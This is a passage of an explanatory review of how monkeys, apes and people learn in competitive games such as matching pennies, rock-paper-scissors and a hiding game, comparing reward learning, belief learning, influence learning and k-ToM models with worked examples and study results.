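The models do differ in how far preferences move. If the ape in the grape example had searched the right hand on all ten trials and found three grapes, a reward learner that weighted the trials equally would value the right hand at 0.3 and leave the untried left hand at its starting value, say 0.5. It would prefer left by 0.2, whereas a belief learner would prefer left by 0.4. Such differences are hard to detect in near-random play.

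Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a win is worth 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0, and a monkey values all three options at 1. The monkey plays rock and loses to the computer's paper. The table shows what each kind of learner does next if α = 0.2 and β = 5.

| Option | What it paid or would have paid | Value, reward learning | Next choice, reward learning | Value, belief learning | Next choice, belief learning |
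|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (chosen) | 0 | 0.8 | 16% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Paper | 1 | 1.0 | 42% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Scissors | 2 | 1.0 | 42% | 1.2 | 67% |

Both learners become less likely to choose rock. The reward learner has no reason to prefer scissors to paper because it tried neither. The belief learner prefers scissors, which would have won. A monkey's choices after a loss can therefore show whether it learns from hypothetical payoffs, meaning the rewards its other options would have brought.

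A hybrid model allows for anything between reward learning and belief learning. It updates every option after every round, with one learning rate for the payoff the monkey received and another for the hypothetical payoffs, which the other options would have given. If the learning rate for hypothetical payoffs is zero, the model is reward learning, and if the two rates are equal, it is belief learning. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the monkey in the example would choose scissors 55% of the time.

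### The rock-paper-scissors experiments

Lee, McGreevy and Barraclough described the first of these experiments in *Learning and decision making in monkeys during a rock–paper–scissors game* (2005). Two monkeys chose by looking at one of three identical green disks, whose positions stood for rock, paper and scissors. According to Lee and Wang, the monkeys received two drops of juice for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. At equilibrium, each player chooses each option a third of the time.

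The computer opponents worked like algorithms 0, 1 and 2 in matching pennies. When the computer chose at random, each monkey had a favourite disk. When the computer began to exploit patterns in their choices, the monkeys used the three disks about equally but tended to pick the one that would have beaten the computer's last choice. After the computer played rock, for instance, they were more likely to choose paper. Economists call this the Cournot best response, and with only two options it becomes win-stay/lose-switch.

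The final opponent also examined the monkeys' rewards, so it could detect this habit. Both monkeys then followed the habit less, but still did so on 36.0% of rounds, significantly above the 33.3% expected by chance. The remaining habit reduced their rewards only slightly. If a monkey picks one option 36% of the time and each of the others 32% of the time, an opponent that always plays the best counter limits it to an average of 0.32 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 = 0.96 drops a round, instead of 1.

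This figure alone is weak evidence for belief learning. After a win, the best reply to the computer's last choice is to repeat the same choice, which a reward learner would also do. Lee and Wang write that the results were largely consistent with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, the 2005 paper reports that a model combining features of reward learning and belief learning described the monkeys' play better than a simple model of either kind. It interprets this to mean that monkeys adjust their choices according to both actual and hypothetical payoffs.

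Abe and Lee (2011), in *Distributed coding of actual and hypothetical outcomes*, tested this with three other monkeys and a biased version of the game. A win earned two, three or four units of juice, depending on the option, and the equilibrium was to choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Half a second after the monkey chose, all three disks changed colour to show how much juice the chosen disk would give and how much the other two would have given. The positions of rock, paper and scissors changed without warning between blocks of trials, so the monkeys repeatedly had to work out which disk was which.

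All three monkeys were more likely to repeat a choice after winning than after losing or tying, as both reward learning and belief learning predict. After a loss or a tie, they were also more likely to switch to the disk that would have won than to the other unchosen disk, which simple reward learning does not predict. By the Bayesian information criterion, the belief-learning and hybrid models fit better than reward learning in more than 95% of each monkey's sessions. In the hybrid model, the learning rate for hypothetical payoffs was well above zero but lower than the rate for actual payoffs. A hybrid can fit best because it allows this intermediate weight, whereas reward learning ignores hypothetical payoffs and belief learning weights them as heavily as actual ones.

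Learning this way did not earn the monkeys more juice, because the computer exploited any pattern it produced in their choices. Two of them earned less on average when the payoffs they received influenced their choices more strongly. The monkeys seem to have been using a general way of learning that they could not fully switch off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they adopted it as a winning strategy.

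Abe and Lee also recorded from neurons in two areas at the front of the brain while the colours were showing. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 66 of 308 neurons changed their firing with the size of the win the monkey had missed, as did 34 of 201 in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in evaluating rewards. A larger share of dorsolateral neurons responded differently depending on which disk would have won (17%, against 8% in the orbitofrontal cortex). A brain that learns the values of unchosen actions needs a signal like this to credit the missed reward to the right action.

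The monkey could do all of this without knowing that it had an opponent, because the colours showed it directly what reward the other disks would have given. It could have learned in the same way from three slot machines that displayed their payouts after every round. The experiments are therefore good evidence that monkeys learn from rewards they did not receive, but much weaker evidence that they represent another player.

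### The token game

Hyojung Seo, Xinying Cai, Christopher Donahue and Daeyeol Lee, all then at Yale, published a more demanding test in 2014. They returned to matching pennies, but the monkeys now played for tokens, shown as disks on the screen, that they could later exchange for juice. Wang and Kwan point out that tokens allow researchers to track losses as well as gains.

*Therapeutic doses of ketamine acutely attenuate the aversive effect of losses* (Oemisch and Seo, 2024) describes a later version of the game in detail. Three monkeys, P, Y and B, played as the matcher. The experimenters adjusted the payoffs so that the animals would behave similarly.

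| Result | Monkey P | Monkeys Y and B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match | Gains 1 token | Gains 2 tokens |
| Choices differ | No change, or loses 2 tokens | No change, or loses 1 token |

One disk was "risky" and the other "safe". If the choices differed, a monkey was more likely to lose tokens than to keep them after picking the risky disk, and more likely to keep them after picking the safe one. The disks stayed in place for 40 trials and could then swap positions. A monkey that collected six tokens received six drops of apple juice and started again with two to four free tokens.

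The bias changes the equilibrium. In a simple version, a match earns one token, a mismatch on the risky disk costs one, and a mismatch on the safe disk costs nothing. If the monkey chooses the safe disk with probability x, it averages x − (1 − x) tokens when the computer picks the safe disk and 1 − x when the computer picks the risky one. The computer has no better option when these are equal:

2x − 1 = 1 − x

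so x = 2/3. A monkey should favour the safe disk, but only by this much, because the computer would exploit a stronger preference. In the 2014 game, Wang and Kwan report, the monkeys played well but leaned towards the favoured action less than a rational player would.

Most of the monkeys' play looked like ordinary reward learning. According to the Kavli Foundation's *In a Battle Of Wits, an Area of Prefrontal Cortex* (2014), a reprint of Yale's announcement, the animals often repeated choices after winning and switched after losing. Oemisch and Seo found the same in their three monkeys. These monkeys were also more likely to switch after losing tokens than after a round that left their total unchanged, and recent rounds affected their choices more than earlier ones.

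Ketamine, an anaesthetic also used in low doses against depression, weakened the effect of losses. Oemisch and Seo injected the monkeys with 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of ketamine on some days and salt water on others, and fitted a reward-learning model to the data from both. In monkey Y, a loss changed the value of the chosen disk by −3.15 after salt water but only −0.95 after ketamine. The effect of a gain shifted much less, from −0.54 to 0.31. The other two monkeys showed the same pattern. The drug did not noticeably change how long outcomes stayed in memory or how much the monkeys wanted juice, and its effect on losses faded within about an hour.

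This confirms that a monkey's own gains and losses drive much of its play, even against an opponent that exploits predictable reactions to them. But Oemisch and Seo compared only models based on the monkey's own choices and outcomes, so their results can't show whether the monkeys also tracked the computer's choices.

The 2014 experiment addressed that question by looking for rounds on which reward learning failed to predict the monkeys' choices. Lee writes in *Cortical substrates of dynamic social interactions* that the monkeys systematically violated these predictions after specific sequences of choices and outcomes. These were the sequences that prompted the computer to exploit the monkeys.

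Such departures can raise a monkey's win rate. Suppose a monkey that has just won twice on the left goes left again 70% of the time. As in the earlier example of algorithm 1, a program that has detected this habit goes left only 30% of the time in those rounds, so a monkey that keeps to the habit wins only 42% of them. If the monkey reverses the habit and also goes left only 30% of the time, it wins 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, until the program's record reflects the change. A simple reward learner would not reverse its habit then, because the two wins have just raised the value of left.

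The token game is stronger evidence that monkeys track the opponent's choices than the rock-paper-scissors experiments, in which tracking missed payoffs brought no benefit. In the token game, the Yale Daily News reported, the monkeys' winnings rose over time. Their departures clustered after the sequences that the computer exploited, which would not have happened if they had been random lapses.

### Signals in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex

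Seo and her colleagues recorded from single neurons in several areas of the monkeys' brains during the game. According to Lee, neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the midline at the top of the frontal lobe, were the most likely to carry information about the combinations of choices and outcomes that made up the monkeys' more complex strategies. For example, a neuron might respond differently to a win on the left than to a win on the right or a loss on the left.

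The area also showed activity related to switching between the two choices. The stronger this activity, the more a monkey tended to depart from what a simple reward-learning model predicted. Lee suggests that the medial frontal cortex might help carry out such strategies by overriding a habit when following it would put the monkey at a disadvantage.

Lee went further in the Yale Daily News, saying that single neurons in the area were responsible for the switch between simple and complex strategies, but the recordings show only a correlation. To show that the neurons cause the switch, experimenters would have to silence or stimulate them and see whether the monkeys' departures from reward learning changed.

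The signals also fit more than one account of how the monkeys chose. In matching pennies, the monkey's choice and its outcome together reveal what the opponent did. A neuron that responds to the combination could be helping the monkey keep a record of its opponent's choices, or it could equally be helping the monkey remember which of its own actions had been rewarded in similar circumstances.

### Whether the monkeys reasoned about the program

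The researchers interpreted the departures as a form of social reasoning. Yale's announcement said the monkeys anticipated that the computer would exploit predictable choices. Lee told the Yale Daily News that it was controversial whether monkeys had a full theory of mind, but that this experiment showed "at least some primitive form" of it. In his summary of the research, he used the more cautious term "high-order strategies", which describes how complicated the monkeys' play was, not what they understood.

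The findings rule out the idea that a monkey keeps one value for each disk and updates it after each reward. They are also hard to explain with the simplest belief-learning model, in which the monkey keeps a single running estimate of how often the computer goes left. With only that estimate, the monkey couldn't expect a different choice after one particular sequence. It would need separate estimates for separate sequences, such as how often the computer goes left after the monkey has won twice on the left.

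A reward learner could make the same improvement. Suppose it remembered the last two rounds. Each round has four possible combinations of choice and result (left or right, won or not), so there are 16 histories, and it would need a value for each disk after each history, or 32 values in all. If going right tended to win after two wins on the left, it would gradually learn to go right then. Its choices would counter the program's strategy without it knowing that a program was analyzing them. The monkeys' increase in winnings over time fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a sudden insight into how the opponent worked.

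If the computer began to exploit a new habit, a monkey that understood that its opponent punished predictable behaviour might abandon the habit after a few losses, including in situations it had rarely met. A monkey that had learned which disk was rewarded after each history would adjust more slowly, because it would have to relearn those values one by one. In the experiments with algorithms 1 and 2, the monkeys needed many days to adjust to a new opponent, which favours the view that they were relearning values.

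A separate difficulty is that the monkeys' opponent was a computer program. Premack and Woodruff's definition of theory of mind requires an animal to attribute mental states, and the program had none. A monkey might still have attributed some to it by mistake, as people do with machines. But it could also have learned the program's patterns as it would those of any other device that responds to its behaviour. Accurate predictions of the program's choices would not show which of these had happened.

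Seo said the team might run a similar study with two monkeys. Steve Chang, a Yale psychologist who reviewed the paper, told the Yale Daily News that a computer opponent had scientific advantages. For example, the experimenters know exactly which patterns a program exploits, so they can check whether a monkey changes its behaviour specifically after those patterns. With a live opponent, they would first have to infer its strategy from its choices.

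## The view that some primates allow for their own influence on the opponent

A player that only tracks its opponent's choices ignores that the opponent may be learning too. In the token game, the monkeys' choices departed from reward learning in ways that would make sense if they were allowing for this.

Influence learning and the k-ToM models above level 0 both describe a player that allows for its own influence on the opponent. Researchers developed both kinds of model to describe people, and most of the evidence in this section comes from people. However, *Reading wild minds* found that a version of influence learning best described the play of great apes.

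### Influence learning

Suppose the monkey is the matcher, and p is its estimate of the chance that the opponent will go left next. After each round, an influence learner updates the estimate as follows:

new p = p + η(o − p) − λp(1 − p)(c − e)

Here o is the opponent's choice and c is the monkey's own, with 1 for left and 0 for right. The term η(o − p) is ordinary belief learning with learning rate η. In the last term, the influence term, e is the monkey's estimate of the probability that the opponent assigned to the monkey going left, so c − e is the monkey's estimate of the opponent's prediction error. The constant λ sets how much the monkey thinks that error will change the opponent's next choice.

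The form of the influence term follows from the softmax rule. The opponent wins by mismatching, so it goes left with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2e)))

When the monkey goes left, the opponent raises e by a fraction η′ of its prediction error. Given the slope of the softmax curve, p then falls by about 2βη′p(1 − p)(c − e). The constant λ stands for 2βη′, so it is large when the opponent learns quickly and acts consistently on what it has learned. The factor p(1 − p) makes the influence strongest when the opponent is undecided.

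The monkey can't observe e, but it can work backwards from its own estimate of the opponent's behaviour. It asks which expectation would make the opponent go left with probability p:

e = 0.5 − ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2β)

If η = 0.2, β = 5, λ = 2 and p starts at 0.5, then e is also 0.5. Both players go left, so the monkey wins. The prediction error adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to p, and the influence term subtracts 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. The new estimate is 0.35, so the monkey's best reply is to go right. A belief learner with the same learning rate would have raised p to 0.6 and gone left again.

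The rule comes from research on people. Hampton derived it for a version of the inspection game in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (2007), and Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty published the model in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (2008). The table gives the game's payoffs in cents, with the employee's first.

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
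|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Employee shirks | 0, 25 | 50, 0 |

Each role has its own update. The employer estimates the chance p that the employee will work, and the employee estimates the chance q that the employer will not inspect:

new p = p + η₁(P − p) − 4η₂βp(1 − p)(Q − q′)

new q = q + η₁(Q − q) + 5η₂βq(1 − q)(P − p′)

P is 1 if the employee worked, and Q is 1 if the employer did not inspect. The primed letters are what each player thinks the other expected. The numbers 4 and 5 come from the payoffs, measured in units of 25 cents.

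The influence terms have opposite signs because the players have opposite interests. An employer who does not inspect encourages the employee to shirk, which lowers p. An employee who works encourages the employer to stop inspecting, which raises q. In matching pennies, the matcher's term is negative because going left drives the mismatcher away from left. The mismatcher's term is positive because going left draws the matcher towards left. (Hampton's formula for p′ contains a misprint that does not affect these signs: it begins with 4/5, but inverting the employer's choice rule gives 1/5.)

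Sixteen pairs of people played the game, and Hampton discarded one pair for colluding. To compare the models fairly, Hampton fitted each one to the first 70 rounds and scored it on the last 30. The average log-likelihood per choice was −0.674 for influence learning, −0.685 for fictitious play and −0.687 for reward learning. Guessing would have scored −0.693. Influence learning predicted choices best by a small margin, giving people's actual choices a probability of about 51.0%, against 50.4% for fictitious play.

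Hampton also used brain scans to distinguish between the models. In reward learning and fictitious play, a win makes repeating the choice attractive, whereas in influence learning it can make switching attractive. Participants playing the employee had higher activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when they switched than when they stayed, as influence learning predicts. But *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a later study of people with damage to this region, suggests that they can still account for their influence on the opponent.

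### How 1-ToM and 2-ToM players learn

An influence learner infers what its opponent expects from how the opponent appears to behave. The 1-ToM player described in *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) works in the opposite direction. It assumes its opponent is a 0-ToM player and applies the 0-ToM learning rule to its own past choices to work out what the opponent expects. It then uses the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's next choice.

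To do this, the 1-ToM player must estimate, from the opponent's choices, how quickly the opponent learns and how randomly it chooses. After each round, the player adjusts both estimates in the direction that would have made the opponent's latest choice less surprising. It adjusts an estimate more when that estimate is less certain, and when changing it would have affected the prediction more.

In a simplified example, the 1-ToM player is sure that β is 5 but thinks the opponent's learning rate is equally likely to be 0.2 (fast) or 0.02 (slow). Both players go left in the first round. The opponent's choice gives the 1-ToM player no information about the learning rate, because a fast learner and a slow learner were each equally likely to go left or right.

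After that round, a fast learner would put the chance of another left from the 1-ToM player at 0.6, and would itself go left only 26.9% of the time. A slow learner would put the chance at 0.51 and go left 47.5% of the time. If the opponent now goes left again, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it learns fast from 50% to

0.269 / (0.269 + 0.475) = 36%

A fast learner that chose more randomly could also have gone left, so the full model estimates learning speed and randomness together. Each can take any value in a continuous range and can drift during the game.

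A 2-ToM player has a harder problem because its opponent could be either 0-ToM or 1-ToM. It estimates a separate set of learning parameters for each level and tracks how likely each level is. After every round, it multiplies the probability of each level by the chance that an opponent at that level would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a 2-ToM matcher has gone right twice and lost both times because the opponent went left. With a learning rate of 0.2 and β = 5, the two levels lead to very different predictions:

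- A 0-ToM opponent expects the matcher to go right again. It therefore goes left with probability 86%.
- A 1-ToM opponent thinks the matcher has been tracking its choices and will now go left. It therefore goes right with probability 97%.

If the opponent goes right, the probability that it is a 1-ToM player rises from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.14), or about 87%. The 2-ToM player also updates its estimates of the opponent's learning rate and randomness, but it hardly changes the estimates for a level to which it assigns a low probability.

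The calculations get much longer as k increases, but the number of free parameters stays the same. In the version Devaine and colleagues fitted, every level has three: how changeable the player assumes its opponent to be, how randomly the player chooses, and any preference for one side. A model comparison that penalises extra parameters therefore does not favour 0-ToM over 2-ToM for being simpler.

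### The same three rounds under three models

The next table compares three models of the matcher over the same three rounds. Both players go left in the first two rounds and right in the third, so the matcher wins every time. All the learning rates are 0.2, β is 5 and λ is 2. The 1-ToM model is given its opponent's learning rate and randomness. Each cell gives the matcher's estimate of the probability that the opponent will go left next, followed by the probability that the matcher will go left.

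| After round | Both players went | 0-ToM | Influence learning | 1-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.60, 73% | 0.35, 18% | 0.27, 9% |
| 2 | Left | 0.68, 86% | 0.28, 10% | 0.14, 3% |
| 3 | Right | 0.54, 61% | 0.46, 41% | 0.39, 25% |

After two wins on the left, the 0-ToM player will probably go left again, while the 1-ToM and influence-learning players will probably go right. The 1-ToM player's figures depend only on its own past choices, because it believes that the opponent considers only those choices. If the opponent had made the opposite choice in every round, the 1-ToM column would be the same, but the 0-ToM player would favour right. Influence learning uses both players' choices, so its estimates would partly change.

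Players at different levels show different patterns of choice over many games. Devaine and colleagues simulated a thousand games against a random opponent and measured how each player's choices depended on both players' earlier ones. The 0-ToM player tended to copy its opponent's recent choices, whereas the 1-ToM player tended to alternate its own. The 2-ToM player also alternated, and tended to avoid the option its opponent had just chosen. These tendencies predicted 86% of choices at the lowest level but only 72% at level 3, the highest simulated. The choices of more sophisticated players depend on changing beliefs about the opponent, which a fixed set of tendencies cannot fully capture.

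### Which player wins

In a competitive game, a player usually does better if it reasons at a higher level than its opponent. A 0-ToM player can exploit an opponent that repeats its choices, but a 1-ToM player can predict the 0-ToM player because it follows its opponent's choices. A 2-ToM player can anticipate a 1-ToM player. According to *Reading wild minds*, influence learning falls between levels 0 and 1 because it beats 0-ToM in simulations but loses to 1-ToM.

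*Theory of Mind*, another 2014 paper by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, reports that when two players have the same level, on average neither can predict the other. It also reports that players at higher levels have more to estimate, which makes their predictions less accurate.

### Cooperative and competitive versions

The same model can produce opposite behavior depending on what the player thinks the opponent wants. Suppose an ape is looking for a grape that a caregiver has hidden in one hand. If the ape thinks the caregiver is trying to keep the grape, it should expect the caregiver to avoid the hand the ape has been choosing. If it thinks the caregiver wants to feed it, it should expect the grape to be in that hand and keep choosing it.

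In a k-ToM model, switching from one assumption to the other only requires changing the opponent's payoffs. With the three rounds in the table, a cooperative 1-ToM player would go left with probability 91% after the first round, 97% after the second and 75% after the third. Each figure is 100% minus the competitive player's probability, which was 9%, 3% and 25%. The 0-ToM player's choices do not change, because it makes no assumption about what the opponent wants.

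In influence learning, the matcher's influence term changes from negative to positive. After the first round, the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.85 instead of 0.35. (The formula for e changes as well, with a plus sign in place of the minus.)

The equation printed in *Reading wild minds* does not match this derivation. It keeps a minus sign in front of the influence term in both versions, and in the competitive version it adds 1 inside the brackets where the derivation subtracts 1. The error may be only in the printed equation, not in the program that fitted the animals' choices. But the rule the program used matters because the study's main result for apes concerns the cooperative version.

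A player is easy to exploit if it wrongly assumes that its opponent is cooperating. In the simulations in *Reading wild minds*, cooperative 1-ToM players did well against a random sequence that favoured one side, but they lost to competitive 0-ToM and 1-ToM opponents. When both players want to coordinate, reasoning at a lower level than the other player is no longer a disadvantage. The *Theory of Mind* paper tested this with "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Most pairs predicted each other well, and players benefited when the other was more sophisticated.

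Influence learning can also be hard to distinguish from a simple habit. When the opponent is about equally likely to choose either option, p and e are both close to 0.5, and the influence term is roughly −λ(c − 0.5)/4. This pushes the player away from its last choice, so it tends to alternate. In the cooperative version, the sign is reversed and the player tends to repeat its last choice. An animal could have either tendency without thinking about its opponent. The two explanations should differ when the opponent becomes more predictable, because the influence term then shrinks while a fixed habit stays the same. Researchers can look for this difference only if they also fit a model with a habit of repeating or alternating.

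### How people compare

*The Social Bayesian Brain* also provides the human benchmark for the primate research. Its analysis covers 26 adults who played 60-round games against four computer programs. One program followed a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time, and the others were 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM players. Participants had 1.3 seconds to make each choice.

Each person played against all four programs twice. In one version, the instructions described a game of hide and seek against other players, and other participants were in the room. In the other, the person chose between two slot machines in a casino. The programs worked the same way in both versions, and people got the same information about whether they had won.

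People did better when they thought they had human opponents. In hide and seek, they averaged 1.79 more wins than losses per game, but in the casino they averaged 1.28 more losses than wins. These are small differences over 60 rounds, but the gap between the two versions was unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was largest against the 1-ToM program and absent against the random sequence, which suggests that people had not simply stopped paying attention in the casino. However, everyone played hide and seek first, so Devaine and colleagues could not completely rule out fatigue.

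The models that best described people's choices also differed. In hide and seek, the k-ToM models from level 1 upwards did better than influence learning and the models without theory of mind. *Reading wild minds* reports estimated frequencies of 26% for 1-ToM and 59% for 2-ToM. In the casino, simpler models did better, and win-stay/lose-switch did best, although the method sometimes confused it with a more complex model that learns sequences.

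The percentages are statistical estimates from a small group, so they are less precise than they look. In the 2014 paper, 2-ToM was about twice as common as 1-ToM in a comparison that included only levels 1 to 3. This ratio shows how people would divide among those levels if everyone used one of them.

More recent studies agree that most people do more than learn from rewards, but they disagree on which model describes people best. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, had people play one another and then computer programs. Influence learning described most of them best, and reward learning fitted fewer than 10% of those who played other people. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model agents. In the inspection game, influence learning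 was the best model for both people and GPT-5, but the comparison did not include k-ToM. In rock-paper-scissors, k-ToM described GPT-5 best, while a model that continually re-estimates the opponent's level described people best. GPT-5 scored higher than people in that game, though it had a written record of the last ten rounds and they did not.

The casino result suggests caution about the experiments with monkeys. A macaque choosing between two green disks on a screen has little evidence that it is playing an opponent, so its situation is more like the casino than hide and seek. If people use simpler rules in that situation, a monkey that uses only simple rules against a computer might still use more complex ones against an opponent it could see. The apes and monkeys in *Reading wild minds* played against caregivers they knew.

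## Which learning rules seven primate species used in a hiding game

In the hiding game in *Reading wild minds*, a caregiver held out two closed hands, one containing food and the other a small stone. The animal touched or pointed at one hand and received whatever was inside. This is matching pennies with the animal as the matcher, because it wins by picking the hand with the food. A computer program chose which hand held the food, so the researchers knew exactly how each opponent learned. They played the game with seven species of ape, monkey and lemur and asked which learning rule best predicted each animal's choices.

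### Brain size, group size and the choice of species

The researchers also wanted to test two explanations for the evolution of theory of mind. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, it evolved because animals with complex social lives benefit from predicting what their rivals and allies will do. Species that live in larger groups should then use more sophisticated learning rules. According to the cognitive scaffolding hypothesis, theory of mind builds on general mental capacity, so the sophistication of a species' learning rules should depend on brain size instead.

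These predictions are hard to separate because primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups. Across 130 species, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.62. Across the seven species in the experiment, it is −0.37, which does not differ significantly from zero. Gorillas and orangutans have large brains but live in small groups or mostly alone, while mangabeys, African monkeys with much smaller brains, live in the largest groups of the seven.

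The table gives the number of animals that *Reading wild minds* lists for each species. The brain volumes and group sizes come from *Reading Other Minds*, a chapter of a course on Bayesian modelling that re-analyses the same data.

| Species | Animals | Brain volume (cm³) | Average group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gorillas | 5 | 501.5 | 8.5 |
| Chimpanzees | 6 | 357.6 | 43.1 |
| Orangutans | 7 | 349.3 | 1.7 |
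| Sooty mangabeys | 9 | 94.7 | 54.1 |
| Rhesus macaques | 5 | 88.3 | 34.8 |
| Lion-tailed macaques | 4 | 80.0 | 30.7 |
| Ring-tailed lemurs | 4 | 22.9 | 15.0 |

These counts add up to 40, but the article's abstract gives 39 animals. The data file behind *Reading Other Minds* has eight mangabeys instead of nine, which accounts for the difference. The comparison of learning models covered only 35 animals, so it left out at least four. A *Correction* (2017) to the article changed the authors' affiliations and one author's listed roles, but none of these numbers.

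### Training and play

Before the game began, each animal had to show that it understood the choice. The caregiver put food in one hand and a stone in the other, then showed the animal both open hands. The animal got the food only if it clearly indicated the hand that held it, and it moved on after ten correct choices in a row. The caregiver then showed both open hands again, but closed the hand with the stone before the animal chose. After five of these trials, the caregiver closed the hand with the food for five, then both hands for five. An animal that made a mistake had to repeat the whole set.

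Each animal then played 12 sessions of 60 trials, with four sessions against each of three programs. Sessions took place once a day, just before the animal's daily meal. The caregiver rubbed both hands with the food to mask the smell and hid the food in one hand, out of the animal's sight. If the animal picked the wrong hand, the caregiver pretended to eat the food, chewing exaggeratedly, making sounds of pleasure and staring at the animal. A second experimenter typed each choice into a laptop, and the program calculated which hand should hold the food next.

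The researchers stopped a session early if an interruption lasted more than ten minutes, and they left out sessions of 20 trials or fewer. The data file contains 22,644 trials, or about 581 per animal, compared with the 720 per animal that twelve full sessions would give.

The three programs differed in what they could exploit:

- The biased program followed a random-looking sequence that favoured one hand 65% of the time, whatever the animal did.
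- The 0-ToM program put the food where it expected the animal not to search, so it could exploit an animal that kept repeating its choices.
- The 1-ToM program treated the animal as a 0-ToM player, so it could exploit an animal that searched wherever the food had been lately.

The animals received no signal showing which program they faced. But a different caregiver stood in for each program, so an animal could have learned to expect different behaviour from different people.

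### Success rates

On average, the animals won more often than they lost against the biased program. They lost more often than they won against the 0-ToM and 1-ToM programs, by similar margins.

The wins show that the animals understood the basic rules, but not how they chose. An animal that always searched the favoured hand would win 65% of trials. One that used win-stay/lose-switch would search wherever the food had just been and win about 54.5% (0.65² + 0.35²).

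An animal that reliably wins less than half its trials must be following some pattern that the program can exploit, but very different patterns lead to similar losses. In the researchers' simulations, 0-ToM players did worse as the programs became more sophisticated, much as the animals did, even though these players had no understanding of the caregiver. Cooperative 1-ToM players had similar results.

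Differences between species in overall success fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The same team had also found no species differences in its preliminary results for the three apes, two macaques and mangabeys, reported in *Playing hide and seek with primates* (San‑Galli, Devaine and colleagues, 2014). In those results, the apes did no better than the monkeys, and success seemed to vary more between individuals than between species. At least one animal of every species showed mild but statistically significant signs of theory of mind, by the team's measure.

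In the full 2017 data, species with larger brains won less often (p = 0.026), while group size made no significant difference. The researchers had not expected larger brains to be a disadvantage, so they looked for an explanation in how the animals' choices depended on earlier trials.

### How past choices affected the next one

The researchers estimated how strongly each animal's next choice depended on where the food had been and on where the animal itself had searched. They used a logistic regression, which can be written as

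log-odds of searching left = b + Σ A e^(−λt) × (food's position t trials ago) + Σ A′ e^(−λ′t) × (animal's own choice t trials ago)

Left counts as +1 and right as −1, and b is any lasting preference for one hand. A measures the animal's tendency to copy the caregiver's choices, and A′ measures its tendency to repeat its own. The constants λ and λ′ set how quickly the influence of older trials fades.

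Suppose only the last trial matters, with a weight of 0.4 for the food's position and 0.3 for the animal's own choice. If the animal searched left and found the food, the log-odds of searching left again are 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, a probability of 67%. If it searched left and found the stone, the food was on the right, so the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, a probability of 48%. An animal with these weights mostly stays after a win but chooses almost at random after a loss. Win-stay/lose-switch would involve only the weight for the food's position.

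On average, the animals tended to copy their opponent's choices and repeat their own. The strength of both tendencies varied greatly between species, and both were stronger in species with larger brains and in species with larger groups. The animals repeated their own choices less against the 0-ToM program than against the other two, but their tendency to copy did not differ significantly across the three programs.

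In the team's earlier experiment, people suppressed the tendency to copy when they played the 1-ToM program, which exploits it, even though nobody had told them what kind of opponent they faced. None of the seven species did this.

The researchers also compared each animal's weights with those of the rule best suited to beating each program: 0-ToM against the biased program, 1-ToM against 0-ToM, and 2-ToM against 1-ToM. How closely the weights matched helped to explain why success differed between programs and between species with larger and smaller brains.

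The animals' rigid copying resembled a 0-ToM player's, and their more flexible repetition resembled that of a 1-ToM player that treats the game as cooperative. The drop in repetition against the 0-ToM program is weak evidence of insight. That program withholds food from animals that repeat themselves, so an animal that learned only from its own rewards would also repeat less.

### The comparison of ten models

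The researchers then fitted ten models to each animal's choices. Four do not involve theory of mind:

- random choice, with a possible preference for one hand
- win-stay/lose-switch
- reward learning
- 0-ToM

The other six models were influence learning, 1-ToM and 2-ToM, each in a competitive and a cooperative version. The researchers counted all six as compatible with theory of mind. Each model's settings stayed the same across an animal's sessions with one program but could differ between programs.

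For each animal, the researchers calculated the probability that its choices came from one of these six models, then averaged them within each species. A probability of 0.5 means the choices were as likely to have come from these models as from the others. The averages ranged from 0.25 (standard error 0.12) for mangabeys to 0.81 (standard error 0.09) for chimpanzees.

These figures do not measure how much theory of mind an animal has. An average of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the mangabeys clearly fitted one of the six models and the rest clearly did not, or that all leaned moderately towards the simpler models.

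The article graphs separate averages for rhesus and lion-tailed macaques but does not give the numbers in its text. Both averages lie between the mangabeys' 0.25 and the chimpanzees' 0.81. With five rhesus and four lion-tailed macaques, any difference between the two species would be very uncertain.

To find out which models were most common, the researchers divided the species by brain size, with the three ape species in one group and the monkeys and lemurs in the other. They then estimated how common each of the ten models was in each group. If all ten were equally common, each would have a frequency of 10%.

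| Species | Most common models | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | Cooperative influence learning | 50% |
| Monkeys and lemurs | Reward learning | 33% |
| | Win-stay/lose-switch | 28% |

The probability that the apes used more sophisticated rules than the other species was 0.99. Yet even the apes showed no strong evidence of using 1-ToM or 2-ToM, the models that had best described people. The researchers describe this as an evolutionary gap between apes and humans.

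The results for monkeys agree with the early matching pennies experiments, in which reward learning and win-stay/lose-switch described macaques' choices fairly well. They agree less well with the results from the rock-paper-scissors and token games, where macaques did more than learn from their own rewards. The hiding game study did not test a model that combined actual and hypothetical payoffs, and each animal played only a few hundred trials, whereas macaques in laboratories often play tens of thousands.

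### Why expecting help made the apes lose

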